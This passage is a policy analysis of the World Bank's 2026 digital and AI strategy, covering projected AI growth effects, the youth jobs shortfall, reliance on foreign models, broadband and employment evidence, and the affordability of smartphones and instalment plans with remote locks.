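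That is hard to reconcile with Gill's statement that developing economies have more to gain from AI than richer ones. He could reasonably reply that developing economies can raise their low rates of AI use, or that national output doesn't capture benefits such as earlier diagnosis, but the calculation accounts for neither possibility.

The dates are also a problem, because the Bank presents the rates as averages for the 2020s, most of which is over. If AI had added nothing before 2026, advanced economies would need about six extra percentage points of growth in each of the decade's last four years to reach the highest figure. The scenarios make more sense if read as the yearly boost to growth from AI once its effects arrive.

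The estimates could also be too low. Acemoglu's method counts savings on existing tasks and leaves out new inventions, even though AI already contributes to scientific research. The Bank says the most important effects of AI may be the hardest to predict.

For 2035 the Bank models exposure and use separately. It starts with about a quarter of occupations exposed. In its moderate scenario, 2.5 percent of the remaining occupations become exposed each year. In its advanced scenario, AI learns manual work and the rate is 10 percent. The share of occupations still untouched after ten years is then

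- moderate: 0.75 × 0.975^10 ≈ 0.58
- advanced: 0.75 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.26

Occupations differ in size, so the share of workers affected is not the same as the share of occupations. In low- and middle-income countries, 25 percent of workers would be in exposed occupations in the moderate scenario and more than half in the advanced one.

The baseline assumes that 95 percent of people in high-income countries and 75 percent in developing countries will use AI by 2055. Use in developing countries is projected to grow more than tenfold by 2035, but the gap widens from 24 to 46 percentage points because rich countries start far ahead. The starting figures count only ChatGPT users and miss many AI users in China, and the 2055 figures are assumptions. The model therefore illustrates how a gap can widen before it narrows, but does not forecast when that will happen.

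### Could AI close the jobs shortfall?

The Bank justifies its digital strategy mainly by the gap of 780 million between the 1.2 billion young people reaching working age and the about 420 million new jobs.

This is not a forecast of 780 million unemployed people, because some of the 1.2 billion will study or look after children. If six in ten wanted work, there would be 720 million people for 420 million jobs, a shortfall of 300 million. If the 420 million is a net increase in jobs, young people can also replace workers who retire. In countries without unemployment benefits, few people can afford not to work, so they work on a family farm or sell goods in the street, which the Bank may or may not count as a job. The two numbers are good evidence that a great many young people will need work, but the difference between them depends on definitions.

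Even so, the shortfall of 780 million jobs is a useful yardstick for AI. In the most optimistic scenario, AI makes developing economies 8 percent larger after ten years. If employment grew as fast as output, which is a generous assumption, a workforce of three billion would gain 240 million jobs, or 31 percent of the shortfall. Employment should grow more slowly than that, because AI raises output mainly by letting each worker produce more. If each extra 1 percent of output brought 0.3 percent more jobs, AI would add about 72 million jobs, or 9 percent of the shortfall. About 135 million existing jobs are exposed to automation, which could cancel out those gains.

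Making the equipment for AI is another source of work. According to the report's overview, developing countries supply about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems. The chapter on jobs puts their share at about a third, or 39 percent under a narrower definition. China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand lead these exports, so the poorest countries gain little from them.

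AI could improve the quality of work more than it increases the number of jobs. A farmer who loses less of the harvest earns more without changing occupation. That would benefit many of these young people, but it would not provide the 780 million jobs.

### Dependence on foreign models

A country that adapts a foreign model still relies on the company that made it and on the governments that control exports of chips. Ajay Banga gave a similar warning in arguing against relying on big AI. The Bank responds that building everything at home would cost too much and still leave the country dependent, because a national data centre needs foreign chips. Countries that built their own systems would also lose the lower prices of a worldwide market.

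The Bank recommends interoperability instead. A government should buy models and cloud services from several countries and be able to replace any of them without rebuilding the system. Gill compares this to UPI in India and Pix in Brazil, instant-payment networks that many banks and apps share.

The comparison with Pix is imperfect. When a customer sends 100 reais through Pix, every bank has to deliver the same 100 reais. Two language models can give different medical advice on the same question, so a clinic has to test a new model before switching to it. A small country also can't set rules for model makers in California or Hangzhou the way Brazil's central bank does for Pix. Having several suppliers doesn't help if they are all in one country and it restricts exports. The Bank warns that systems bought from rival powers may not work together and may come with conflicting regulations.

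Interoperability is most useful for things a country can own. The Bank advises governments to write contracts that let them move their data to another supplier. A health service could also keep a set of local test questions and download an open-weight model as a backup. If its main supplier withdrew, the service could run the backup on chips it already had or could rent in the region, with somewhat worse answers. This would protect patients, but it would give the country no influence over which languages or abilities the next models have.

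Some governments will want more control than that, for example over a model that handles court files or military information. Training a small model from scratch may then be worth the cost. A national frontier model is much harder to justify, because it would need constant spending to keep up and would still run on imported chips.

### Will general models overtake narrow tools?

General-purpose models are improving so quickly that a ministry's narrow tool could be out of date before the purchase is complete. The Bank recognises this risk and says the uncertainty can make firms delay. Its example of a small model beating a much larger one, the detector of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, dates from 2024. Newer general models are also getting better at languages with little written data, which weakens one of the main reasons for adapting them.

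Advances in frontier models do not help a farmer who has no signal, except by helping developers make better models that run on phones. Even an excellent general model cannot provide a list of the pesticides in stock at the local shop unless someone connects it to that information. Better models will therefore make some kinds of adaptation unnecessary much sooner than others.

The case for adapting AI is therefore strongest when a government pays for resources that can outlast several models, such as recordings of a local language, labelled photographs, digital land records and test questions, and weakest when it pays for a custom model that a ministry has to maintain itself. If a government spends $300,000 on fine-tuning a model that a better one replaces after two years, the work costs $150,000 a year. If it spends the same amount on language recordings that developers use for ten years,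 the cost is $30,000 a year.

### What AI policy costs the budget

In the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, David Grigorian objects to costly public support for building national AI industries. Public debt is already high in much of the developing world, and governments often measure the full cost of such support poorly. Grigorian sees a better opportunity in adopting AI, which governments can encourage through better governance and conditions that let businesses use it productively.

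Grigorian and the Bank agree that most countries should not spend money trying to compete at the frontier of AI, but the Bank wants governments to do more to help developers adapt it. It suggests cheaper access to computing power, grants for data, partial guarantees on loans to start-ups and advance commitments to buy successful tools. These measures cost much less than a frontier model, but some carry hidden costs of the kind that worry Grigorian. A loan guarantee can appear to cost nothing until borrowers default, and a commitment to buy a tool may fall due years after the minister who made it has left office.

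The Bank shares some of this concern and warns that badly designed incentives could leave taxpayers with most of the risk while a few well-connected companies take most of the reward. Uzbekistan, for example, offers tax exemptions and discounted electricity to attract data centres. If a country gave a 100-megawatt data centre a discount of three cents per kilowatt-hour, the subsidy would cost about $26 million a year at full load (100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.03). At $5 per pupil, the same money would give about five million children a year of Rori.

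## October 2026: the strategy's target, money and safeguards

The digital strategy set the Bank's own priorities, unlike the *World Development Report*, which advised governments. Most public details of the strategy come from a press release and the Bank's programme pages.

The World Bank launched the strategy on 20 October, the second day of the Seoul summit, which ran from 19 to 22 October. The Bank had scheduled Ajay Banga to speak about small AI at 9:45 that morning, and the French version of the press release went online at about 10. It was still the evening of 19 October at the Bank's headquarters in Washington, which may be why some accounts place the launch before the summit. The Bank had held similar summits in 2024 and 2025, but this was the first with AI in its name, and Paul (2026), in *World Bank launches first digital strategy to expand internet access*, called it "inaugural".

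### Four priorities and ten standard solutions

Choi had already presented the four priorities in May, under the names access, affordability, ecosystem and AI readiness. In *IDA in Focus*, Patchamuthu, a director in the Bank's digital unit, listed a "WBG Strategy" under July 2025 in a timeline of the Bank's digital work. Staff had probably been following these priorities for months before the October launch, so some results the Bank later credits to the strategy may come from older projects.

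In Choi's slides, the earlier priorities matter more for low-income countries and the later ones for middle-income countries. This fits the evidence that coverage is worst in low-income countries, and a clinic without electricity needs power before it needs any kind of AI. The split is still a little odd, since the Bank recommends small AI especially where power and connections are scarce.

Under the four priorities, the World Bank's *Digital and AI* (2026) lists ten standardised "solutions" that combine policy reform, ways to reduce investors' risk, and public and private money. The Bank aims to design a type of project once and then repeat it. Patchamuthu reports, for example, that in Comoros and Guinea-Bissau the Bank used an approach similar to its telecoms reform in Ethiopia.

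Standard designs could save a lot of time. In Guatemala, the Bank's rural phone scheme took so long to set up that private companies made it unnecessary. A telecoms licence written for one country may need only modest changes for the next, but a crop classifier is harder to reuse because it needs new photographs wherever the crops or diseases differ.

The World Bank expects digital technology to support jobs in five sectors: infrastructure and energy, agribusiness, health care, tourism, and value-added manufacturing (turning raw materials into more valuable goods). Education is not one of the five, although an AI tutor is among the Bank's favourite examples of small AI. The strategy's main target is based on the number of users rather than jobs.

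### How will the Bank count a billion people?

Of the billion people in the World Bank's @A Billion target for 2030, 600 million would use broadband. The other 400 million would be reached with other services, according to the Bank's *Transformación digital e IA* (2026). These are digital services such as an electronic identity or mobile payments. An AI tool could count as one of them, but the target has no separate figure for AI.

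The target sensibly counts people who use broadband rather than people who live within range of a mast. Most offline people already have a signal, so the Bank could meet a coverage target without helping them.

The wording also leaves open whether the two groups can overlap. In May the World Bank (2026) described the goal as a billion people using broadband "or" digital services, and tied it to two separate measures in its Scorecard, the set of results it tracks across all its work. If a woman in rural Kenya buys her first smartphone through a payment plan the Bank supports, then uses it to reach a government service the Bank also financed, she could appear in both totals. If nobody appears twice, 600 million broadband users and 400 million service users make a billion people. If half of the service users also count as broadband users, the total is 800 million people, and if all of them do,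 it is 600 million. Projects usually report totals rather than names, so the Bank would find it hard to remove the duplicates afterwards.

The count also depends on whether it includes people who were already online. The World Bank (2024) credited earlier projects with "new or improved access" for 112 million people. Patchamuthu reports 4.1 million new broadband subscriptions in Ethiopia and better service for 10 million existing subscribers. Counting both groups gives a total more than three times the number of new subscriptions. Better service benefits existing subscribers, but it doesn't reduce the number of people offline.

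The figures for digital services are even less precise. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, 176 million people used "new or enhanced" digital services through the Group's projects, according to a Bank text that eTrade for all republished. If the count for @A Billion began that year, the Bank would already have reached 44 percent of the 400 million. Adding up the yearly figures would also count someone who used the same service for three years as three people.

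Even "use" can mean several things. Patchamuthu reports that the Bank's support helped to open 8.4 million mobile money accounts in Niger and enabled 151,000 people to make or receive payments, though the second figure may refer to a narrower part of the project. The number of accounts is a poor measure of the number of users, because one person can hold several accounts and use none of them.

The hardest question is how many people would have got online anyway. ITU's latest estimates put the number of people offline at 2 billion, down from 2.1 billion a year earlier, while the world's population grew by about 70 million. That implies roughly 170 million more people online in a year. At the same pace, the world would add about 680 million internet users in the four years to the end of 2030, though the offline totals are rounded, so the true figure could be well above or below this. If the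 Bank counted every new user in every country where it has a digital project, ordinary growth could account for most of the 600 million.

A fairer test would compare countries or districts that had a project with similar ones that didn't. The resulting number would be smaller than a simple count, but it would measure what the Bank had added. The Bank's evaluators attempted such a comparison for mobile phones in 2011.

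### A $6 billion portfolio and no clear new money

The Bank says its digital lending portfolio is a record $6 billion, in more than 60 projects. In a report for the United Nations, it put the portfolio at $3.3 billion in 44 projects in mid-2022. On these figures, the portfolio's value has grown by about 15 percent a year.

A portfolio is the total the Bank has committed to projects still under way, and the Bank pays it out over several years. If the average project lasted six years, the Bank would spend about $1 billion of the $6 billion each year. The whole portfolio comes to $6 for each of the billion people in the target.

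The Bank's largest digital programmes cost more than that. Paradi-Guilford, a digital specialist at the Bank, described a $2.48 billion programme that is meant to bring internet access and digital services to 180 million people in Eastern and Southern Africa. At that cost, about $14 per person, reaching a billion people would take nearly $14 billion, more than twice the current portfolio.

The comparison is rough because the portfolio leaves out a lot of digital spending. Patchamuthu counts another 206 projects in 65 countries with digital components, such as a health project that pays for electronic records. Phone companies also spend their own money, and the strategy depends on persuading them to spend more.

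Most of the portfolio is for poorer countries. Patchamuthu puts IDA's share at $4.98 billion, in 42 projects and 38 countries. If the two totals are comparable, only about $1 billion is left for countries that borrow from IBRD, such as India, Indonesia and Brazil. Favoring poorer countries is a reasonable use of cheap public money, since richer borrowers have larger private markets. But most offline people live in middle-income countries. Although some of those countries can also borrow from IDA, the Bank can't reach its target without many users in places where it lends relatively little.

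The Bank does not appear to have announced new funding with the strategy. IANS's *World Bank unveils first digital strategy* (2026) reported that the strategy would combine the Bank's financing, policy advice, private investment and guarantees to suit each country's priorities. It also noted that the announcement included no separate allocation for India.

A strategy can change what the Bank lends for without increasing how much it lends. Governments decide what to borrow for, within limits that vary by country. Most IDA money comes as a three-year allocation for each country, so a finance minister who uses $50 million of it for broadband generally has $50 million less for roads or clinics. Regional programmes can draw on a separate pool of money, which makes them attractive to small countries.

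IDA has also promised to support 50 countries in expanding broadband or basic digital systems such as identity registers, and it already has digital projects in 38. The promise is easy to check, but a country counts as supported however many people its project reaches.

The World Bank's page on digital infrastructure gives a reason to doubt that the strategy needs a bigger budget: "financing alone is seldom the binding barrier". The Bank says companies are unwilling to invest because of sparse populations, low incomes, weak regulation and a lack of competition. Its own record supports this for networks, because its regulatory reforms succeeded twice as often as its projects to subsidise access. The argument is weaker for phones and data. If a family can't afford a smartphone, someone has to make it cheaper, and competition may not lower the price enough.

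### How Ethiopia combined loans, investment and guarantees

Ethiopia is the Bank's clearest example of the whole Group working on one problem. The state owned the country's only telecoms company, and service was limited and expensive. Over four years, according to Patchamuthu, each part of the Group did a different job:

- IDA helped the government set up an independent regulator, open the market and sell part of the state company. It also paid for broadband in schools and public institutions.
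- IFC advised on the first full-service licences for private operators, then helped to finance Safaricom Ethiopia, the new competitor.
- MIGA issued $1 billion in guarantees.

IDA provided a $76 million "first-loss" layer for the guarantees, so it would pay covered losses first, up to that amount. If covered losses reached $200 million, IDA would pay the first $76 million, and MIGA and any reinsurers would pay the other $124 million. IDA was risking $76 million of donors' money to support $1 billion of cover, about 13 times as much.

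MIGA mainly insures against political risks, so its cover differs from the default guarantee in the earlier $100 million cable example. An investor could claim if war destroyed its masts or the government seized them, but not if too few customers signed up. This cover was still valuable in Ethiopia, which had recently been through a civil war.

The price of mobile data bundles fell by 90 percent, which is hard to explain without competition. The lower price probably helped far more people than the broadband in public buildings. The 4.1 million new subscriptions are a more modest result, equal to about 3 percent of a population of some 130 million, and some people have more than one.

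The order of the steps was important. Safaricom could not have entered without a licence, and a licence would have been of little use if the state had both owned a competitor and regulated the market. A loan for new masts before the reforms would only have enlarged a monopoly.

Combining these jobs in one institution also creates a conflict of interest. The Group helped set up the regulator, advised on the licences and then financed a company that the regulator supervises. If that company later asked for a rule that hurt a smaller rival, the Group would have a financial interest in the regulator's decision. Separate teams and public licence terms can reduce the problem but not remove it. The strategy's promise to bring the public and private arms together makes such conflicts more likely.

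### "Wide but thin" finance for AI

Eight weeks before the launch, Kunal Walia's article *Financing AI Transformation in LMICs* (2026) criticised how development banks pay for AI in low- and middle-income countries. Walia called their investment "wide but thin". The banks had funded pilots, such as a tool for Armenia's tax authority and experiments with municipalities in Chile, and infrastructure, such as broadband in West Africa and digital identity in the Philippines. They had also supported cybersecurity and regulation. Walia thought they were investing in components rather than systems, and that it was unclear whether they were set up to finance AI on a large scale.

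Suppose a health ministry wants an AI tool to help nurses in 2,000 clinics. One project might connect the clinics to the internet, another might pay for electronic records, and a grant might pay for a pilot in 20 clinics. Even if all three succeed, nurses in the other 1,980 clinics may still have no tool, because nobody has budgeted for training, local testing, repairs and the monthly bill for the model.

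The criticism covers several banks, and some of Walia's examples come from the World Bank's counterparts in Latin America, Asia and Europe. The World Bank does not seem to have replied directly, but Banga described the digital strategy in similar terms, as a way to bring the pieces together. In *Data and AI*, the Bank says it aims to align regulation, implementation and governance, and to encourage experiments and "scaling" in priority sectors. It also helps governments expand computing capacity and data.

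This answers the criticism in principle, but the Bank's evaluators give a reason to be careful about larger and more complete projects. When they reviewed its computer systems from 2003 to 2010, they found that having too many parts was a common design fault. A project that pays for connections, records, software and training all at once can get stuck in more ways than a project that pays for only one of them. It may be better to agree on the whole system at the start, then finance it in stages, paying for each only when the previous one works.

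Running costs are harder to cover, because they continue after the loan ends. If the tool for nurses cost $3 million to introduce and $1 million a year to run, a five-year project could pay the full $8 million. In year six, the ministry would have to find $1 million in its own budget. A funder could test the ministry's commitment by reducing the project's share of the running costs each year, from 100 percent in the first to 20 percent in the fifth.

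The Bank is also using AI to address slow purchasing, another old problem. Patchamuthu describes Project IQ, a tool that automates procurement documents and reduces errors. The Bank says delays fell by over half and savings exceeded $100 million when it tried the tool in Indonesia. Faster purchasing would be especially useful for buying AI, which becomes outdated quickly.

### Do the safeguards bind borrowers?

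The Bank says that data privacy, cybersecurity and fraud protections apply across all four priorities. Choi's list in May had online safety in place of fraud. Choi also added a fifth element, responsible AI, to the four Cs. It includes the capacity to enforce and update rules, which fills part of the gap that the original four left.

A borrower's legal duties come mainly from its loan agreement, and the strategy does not create any by itself. A privacy promise in the strategy therefore binds a government only if the Bank makes it a condition of a particular loan. A private company's duties to the Group come from its contract with IFC or MIGA.

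Such conditions can be strict. Before paying for a national identity register, the Bank could require a data protection law, an independent security test and a way for people to see who has viewed their record. For a budget loan, it could make the law one of the steps the government must take before receiving any money. But passing a law is much easier than enforcing it, and a data protection office with five employees and no power to fine a ministry would satisfy a badly written condition.

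The Bank also loses influence over time. Suppose it lends $100 million for a register and pays the money out over five years. If the government misuses the records in the second year, the Bank can stop the remaining payments. In the sixth year it can withhold only future loans, yet the register may be in use for decades. Ethiopia's digital identity system already holds the records of more than 36.6 million people.

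Privacy is the most difficult of the three protections because the borrowing government may itself be the threat. A government usually wants to keep hackers out of its databases and stop criminals from stealing benefits, but it may not want to stop its own police from searching those databases. The Bank's 2016 warning about unaccountable governments applies here, and a technical standard alone can't solve that problem. An independent court or regulator might, and so might collecting less data.

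A first smartphone and a mobile money account also expose their owner to scammers, and the phone company or payment provider is usually better placed than a ministry to stop them. Anti-fraud conditions in a loan to the government would not bind that company unless the country's regulator imposed them. IFC could write such conditions directly into its own investments in such companies.

Much of what Choi advises governments to do about AI tools is voluntary. Choi suggests ethical guidelines suited to local conditions, training for civil servants, and channels for people to report misuse. Reporting channels are cheap and could be useful quickly if someone has the authority to suspend a tool after a serious report.

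The Bank is also developing an AI tool to detect environmental and social problems in its construction projects, partly from social media. It might pick up a complaint about unsafe work or a lost home sooner than an inspector would. But people who are offline can't post complaints, so the tool could make a project in a poorly connected district look safer than it is, and the Bank would still need inspectors there.

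### The first steps

Along with the strategy, the Bank announced an initiative to give developing countries shared access to computing power, starting in Africa and Latin America. It had also organised a hackathon on small AI for 3 and 4 October and invited the winning teams to present their work in Seoul.

Michael Kremer spoke at the summit as the Bank's chief economist, the post Indermit Gill had held when the *World Development Report* came out in August. Kremer shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for experiments on ways to reduce poverty, and has long promoted advance commitments to buy useful inventions. His appointment could be important for small AI, which needs more trials and more reliable buyers.

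In at least one country, the Bank's lending had begun to change before the launch. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Mauritania and World Bank Expand WARDIP Programme to Include AI Infrastructure* that Mauritania and the Bank agreed in June on extra money for an existing West African digital programme and widened it to include AI infrastructure and skills. Adding to a project is usually faster than starting one because the staff and legal agreements are already in place.

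New projects take longer because the Bank often needs a year or more to prepare a loan. Almost any project that its board approved between the launch and December 2026 would therefore have been designed before the launch. The first loans planned from the start under the public strategy will probably reach the board in late 2027. That leaves about three years until the deadline for @A Billion, and a cable or an identity register can easily take that long to reach its first users. Most of the billion people will therefore have to come from existing projects, additions to them, and private companies that move faster than the Bank.

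## October 2026: plans for networks, cheaper phones, digital services and skills

Private companies will connect people who are still offline only if doing so is profitable. Most of these people are poor, and many live in sparsely populated areas. With its first three priorities, the Bank is trying to make networks cheaper to build, phones cheaper to buy and online services more useful.

### From the submarine cable to the village mast

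When a student in Malawi opens a web page, the data typically reach Africa through a submarine cable, cross a neighbouring country by land, travel along Malawi's fibre backbone and cover the last few kilometres by radio from a mast. A gap or a monopoly anywhere on this route raises the price for everyone further along. The World Bank says it will help countries fill gaps at every stage.

*Wired for Work*, a paper for IFC (Grover 2025), suggests a different source of money for each stage of a network. Private investors can often pay for submarine cables, as Google did with its Equiano cable. National backbones may suit partnerships between companies and governments. India's BharatNet, for example, offers subsidies to draw companies into rural broadband. The last mile in rural areas may need public money.

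A cheap submarine cable helps little if one company owns the only route inland. This is one reason retail prices in East Africa fell much less than wholesale prices after new cables arrived. Open-access rules require the owner of a backbone to sell capacity to its rivals on fair terms. Grover reports that investment in submarine cables and last-mile networks can reduce prices by up to 21 percent.

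Sharing masts can make competition possible where there are too few customers to pay for two masts. For example, if a mast costs $1,500 a month, including repayment of the building cost, and each customer brings in $3 a month, two networks with separate masts need 1,000 customers between them to cover that cost, but only 500 if they share one.

| Customers in the area | Monthly revenue | Profit with two separate masts | Profit with one shared mast |
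|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | $3,600 | $600 | $2,100 |
| 700 | $2,100 | −$900 | $600 |
| 400 | $1,200 | −$1,800 | −$300 |

With 700 customers, two companies can compete only if they share a mast, and with 400, even a shared mast needs a subsidy of $300 a month. Grover estimates that sharing saves 15 to 72 percent of costs. The range is probably so wide because some companies share only the site, while others also share radios and cables. Regulators have to watch these arrangements because companies that share equipment may find it easier to agree on prices.

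With the World Bank's support, the Philippines adopted a common policy on towers and lifted limits on foreign ownership. IFC then helped build rural towers. Internet use among people aged 10 and over rose from 43.0 percent in 2019 to 67.3 percent in 2024. The pandemic also pushed people online in those years, so the reforms explain only part of the increase.

The Bank makes a stronger claim about Kosovo, where its project improved broadband for 240 schools and 4,500 households. It calls Kosovo's high rate of fast internet subscriptions, among the best in Europe, a "direct outcome" of these investments. But the project reached only between 1 and 2 percent of Kosovo's households, so other factors must explain most of the high rate.

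### Guarantees, public customers and electricity

Guarantees help when a project would make money but investors fear a disaster. Suppose a company wants to borrow $50 million for a backbone network in a country with a history of coups. Lenders ask for 14 percent interest, but would accept 9 percent with a guarantee against political risk. The guarantee would save the company $2.5 million in interest in the first year, minus the guarantee fee, or up to $5 for each of 500,000 customers. A guarantee would not make the mast with 400 customers profitable, because it loses money even if nothing goes wrong.

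A government can also be a customer. Malawi's government bought broadband in bulk for public services, which gave companies a reason to build fibre across the country. The project connected more than 500 hospitals and schools and brought Wi-Fi to over 83,000 students. The Bank also says the project helped extend connectivity to 8.5 million people, which probably means they gained a signal, not that they all went online. Many small businesses in Malawi still do without digital tools, because devices cost too much relative to their revenue and owners lack the skills to use them.

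The strategy calls for planning power and broadband together where both are missing. A mast without grid electricity often runs on diesel brought in by road, while a village solar grid sells little electricity at first because households are poor. If planners put both in the same village, the grid gains a steady customer and the mast needs less diesel. People can also charge their phones at home, and builders can hang fibre from the power poles instead of digging a trench. But a delay to one project can hold up the other.

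Grover cites an estimate that universal broadband in developing countries would cost $520 billion over a decade with 4G, or $940 billion with an upgrade to 5G. The Bank's $6 billion digital portfolio is about 1 percent of the lower figure, so the choice of technology matters. Large, sparsely populated areas such as those in Malawi may do best with 4G, while busy networks such as Pakistan's may need 5G.

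### Did faster internet create jobs?

The World Bank says fast internet raises a person's probability of having a job by "up to 13 percent". Grover traces the figure to *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019), a study of 12 African countries around the time new submarine cables reached the coast, between 2009 and 2012.

The method compares the change in employment near fibre lines with the change farther away. If employment rose from 60 to 66 percent near a line and from 58 to 60 percent farther away, the estimated effect of fast internet would be four percentage points (6 − 2). This removes the effect of anything that changed employment equally in both kinds of place, such as a national recession, but not the effect of a new road along the fibre line.

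Hjort and Poulsen found employment increases of 2.2, 4.6 and 7.7 percentage points in three sets of surveys. The 13 percent figure matches the largest of these, since 7.7 points is about 13 percent of a starting employment rate of 58 percent. The Bank's *Africa's Pulse* report gave a lower figure of 5 to 7 percent, according to TheCable.

Sangnier (2023), in *A (partial) Replication Study of Hjort and Poulsen (2019)*, reproduced most of the results from the original files, but the results could still be wrong if the map was wrong. Roodman (2024) checked the geography in a comment with the same title as the original paper. Hjort and Poulsen had counted places as connected if they were within about 560 metres of a fibre line, and compared such places with others up to 11 kilometres away. Most Africans with broadband got it by radio, often much farther from the fibre than 560 metres.

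In the survey with the largest effect, the places counted as connected had less 3G coverage than the others on a 2014 map. Roodman drew wider zones, which matched real coverage much better, and corrected some locations. The average effect across the three sets of surveys fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.4 or 0.5. The margin of error runs from about −1 to 2 points, so the revised result is compatible with no effect or a modest gain, but not with the original average.

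Roodman's criticism seems strong enough that the Bank should stop using the 13 percent figure without qualification. A defender of the original paper could argue that a narrow zone captures offices with wired connections, where fast internet may matter most. Roodman replied that copper wires can carry broadband much farther than 500 metres, and that many surveys did not record locations precisely enough for so narrow a zone.

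The difference matters for spending decisions. Suppose a $10 million network serves a district with 100,000 adults. An effect of 7.7 points would bring 7,700 people into work at about $1,300 each, while an effect of 0.5 points would bring in 500 at $20,000 each.

Other studies give more reason for optimism. Hjort and Tian (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Internet Connectivity in Developing Countries*, reviewed 153 studies and found sizable effects in many settings, though not all. Hjort also co-wrote the disputed paper, but the review covers many other researchers' work:

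- In rural areas of the Philippines, researchers chose at random where to put phone towers and found large economic benefits, especially for self-employed people and those who migrated for work. The towers brought phone calls as well as internet access, so some of the benefits may have come from the calls.
- Across 14 countries, 10 percentage points more 3G coverage raised employment by 2.1 points. The researchers used the fact that 3G spread more slowly where lightning was common. Taken literally, the result means that going from no coverage to full coverage would raise employment by 21 points, which is hard to believe.

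In Tanzania, Bahia, Castells and colleagues (2023) found that 3G coverage raised household consumption by 7 to 11 percent and cut poverty by 5 to 7 percentage points, largely because more people worked. A Bank study summarised by ITIF (2026) found that fast broadband in Türkiye raised formal employment and wages, especially for women and in jobs that people could do from home. Poor countries have fewer such jobs. Grover also notes that fibre in Kenya mainly helped larger firms, because smaller ones struggled to pay for what else they needed to benefit from it.

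The Bank also says that a 10 percent rise in broadband adoption can add up to 2 percent to a developing country's GDP. Growth also lets more people buy broadband, so a correlation between the two would overstate broadband's effect on growth. Faster internet probably helps employment in many places, but the likely gain is well below the Bank's headline figure, and people need a device to benefit.

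### What a first smartphone costs

GSMA measures affordability by comparing phone prices with monthly income per person. Under a common rule, a phone is affordable if it costs no more than 15 to 20 percent of that income, according to TelecomLead's *Affordable Smartphones Could Connect 2 bn More People*. By this rule, a typical entry-level phone is affordable on an average income across low- and middle-income countries as a whole, but not in sub-Saharan Africa. For the poorest fifth of people, it costs far more than the limit in both groups of countries.

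| Entry-level phone with internet access | Low- and middle-income countries | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Median price, 2024 | $54 | $39 |
| Share of average monthly income, 2024 | 16% | 26% |
| Share for the poorest fifth, as reported in 2025 | 48% | 87% |
| Share for the poorest fifth, end of 2025 | 44% | 76% |

Mobile data has become cheaper relative to income. TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* puts its cost in sub-Saharan Africa at about 2 percent of average monthly income in 2024. BusinessDay reports a higher figure for Africa, 3.9 percent, down from 7.3 percent in 2018. The two sources probably use different data bundles. Most people in low-income countries cannot afford fixed broadband, which cost a third of monthly income there in 2022 (World Bank, 2024).

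Suppose a couple in the poorest fifth in sub-Saharan Africa together earn $105 a month. A phone costs $40 upfront or 12 monthly payments of $4, and data costs $3 a month.

| | First month | First year |
|---|---|---|
| One phone, paid in cash | $43 (41% of income) | $76 (6%) |
| One phone, in instalments | $7 (7%) | $84 (7%) |
| Two phones, paid in cash | $86 (82%) | $152 (12%) |
| Two phones, in instalments | $14 (13%) | $168 (13%) |

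Some families can afford the cost when it is spread over a year but not in the first month, which is the argument for instalments. The example also shows why a couple might buy only one phone, which the husband often controls. BusinessDay reports that an entry-level handset costs 23 percent of women's monthly income, compared with 12 percent of men's.

These prices are already out of date. GSMA reported in September 2026 that memory chip prices had more than doubled over the two quarters to the start of the year, then risen another 80 to 90 percent in the second quarter. Together, these increases made memory at least 3.6 times as expensive. If memory accounted for $8 of a $40 phone's cost, the same phone would now cost about $61.

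GSMA attributes the increase to demand from AI data centres, so the data centre boom is raising the price of the phones that small AI is supposed to run on. Manufacturers may respond by putting less memory in their cheapest phones, which would leave even less room for a language model. Many Africans who are already online have phones that couldn't run one anyway. In 2025, 60 percent of the continent's mobile internet subscribers used 3G smartphones or feature phones, according to Semafor.

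Before the increase, GSMA estimated that a $30 phone could be affordable for almost 1.6 billion more people and a $20 phone for around 2.2 billion. It now considers both prices unattainable. Under the strategy, the Bank plans to lower the cost of entry-level phones through partnerships with manufacturers, phone companies, lenders and refurbishers, but it has little influence over memory prices.

### Instalments and remote locks

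A phone lender usually knows little about its customers, many of whom have never had a loan. In the example, the lender buys a phone for $40 and collects $48. If one customer in three stops paying halfway, it collects an average of $40 per phone, which leaves nothing to cover interest, staff or fraud. The lender then has to raise its price, and the customers who do pay bear the increase.

Many lenders therefore install software that can lock the phone remotely, so they don't need to send anyone to take it back. After a missed payment, the owner may see only a payment screen and an emergency call button until they pay.

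Lenders seldom publish comparable default rates, but a related experiment in Uganda suggests that locks reduce defaults. The economists Paul Gertler, Brett Green and Catherine Wolfram tested school-fee loans secured by a home solar system that the lender could switch off. The lock reduced the default rate by 19 percentage points. If a phone lender achieved the same reduction, from 33 to 14 percent, its average receipts would rise from $40 to about $44.60.

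Locking may have different effects on phones, because people use them to earn money. A motorcycle taxi driver with a locked phone may lose the customers whose fares would have paid the next instalment. A lock can also cut someone off from a mobile money account or a health worker. Other risks are small daily payments that obscure the total price, a lock that stays on after the last payment, and software that collects far more personal data than the lender needs.

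The Bank says it will support "responsible" instalment schemes for phones. It could require lenders to state the full price, allow a few days' grace on late payments, keep mobile money and emergency calls working on a locked phone, and remove the lock once the phone is paid off. It could also guarantee part of a lender's losses so that poorer customers qualify. But the lender should bear some of each loss, or it will have little reason to check whether customers can afford the phone.

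### Used phones and lower taxes

Refurbishers repair used phones and resell them, usually with a short warranty. A three-year-old phone from a rich country may have more memory than a new one at the same price. But its battery may be weak, and its manufacturer may soon stop sending security updates, which is dangerous if the owner uses the phone to access savings. Higher memory prices will probably make used phones more expensive too, because more buyers will want them.

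Governments can lower prices quickly by cutting taxes. If a $40 phone carries a 10 percent import duty and 16 percent value-added tax, the buyer pays $51.04 (40 × 1.10 × 1.16). Removing only the duty saves $4.64, and removing both saves $11.04. At a million phones a year, removing both would cost the government about $11 million annually, and shops might keep part of the saving.

South Africa removed its luxury duty from only the cheapest handsets, so less of the benefit goes to rich buyers. GSMA told Semafor that the change had helped poorer people get online. GSMA isn't neutral, since its members sell mobile data and gain from cheaper phones. But the basic argument is right, because it makes little sense for a government to tax farmers' first smartphones as luxuries while borrowing to bring those farmers online.

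### One farm subsidy, three systems

People will pay for phones and data more readily if they can do something useful with them. The third priority includes digital public infrastructure, whose identity, payment and data systems can work together in a single transaction. Suppose a government offers $30 for fertiliser to anyone who farms less than two hectares:

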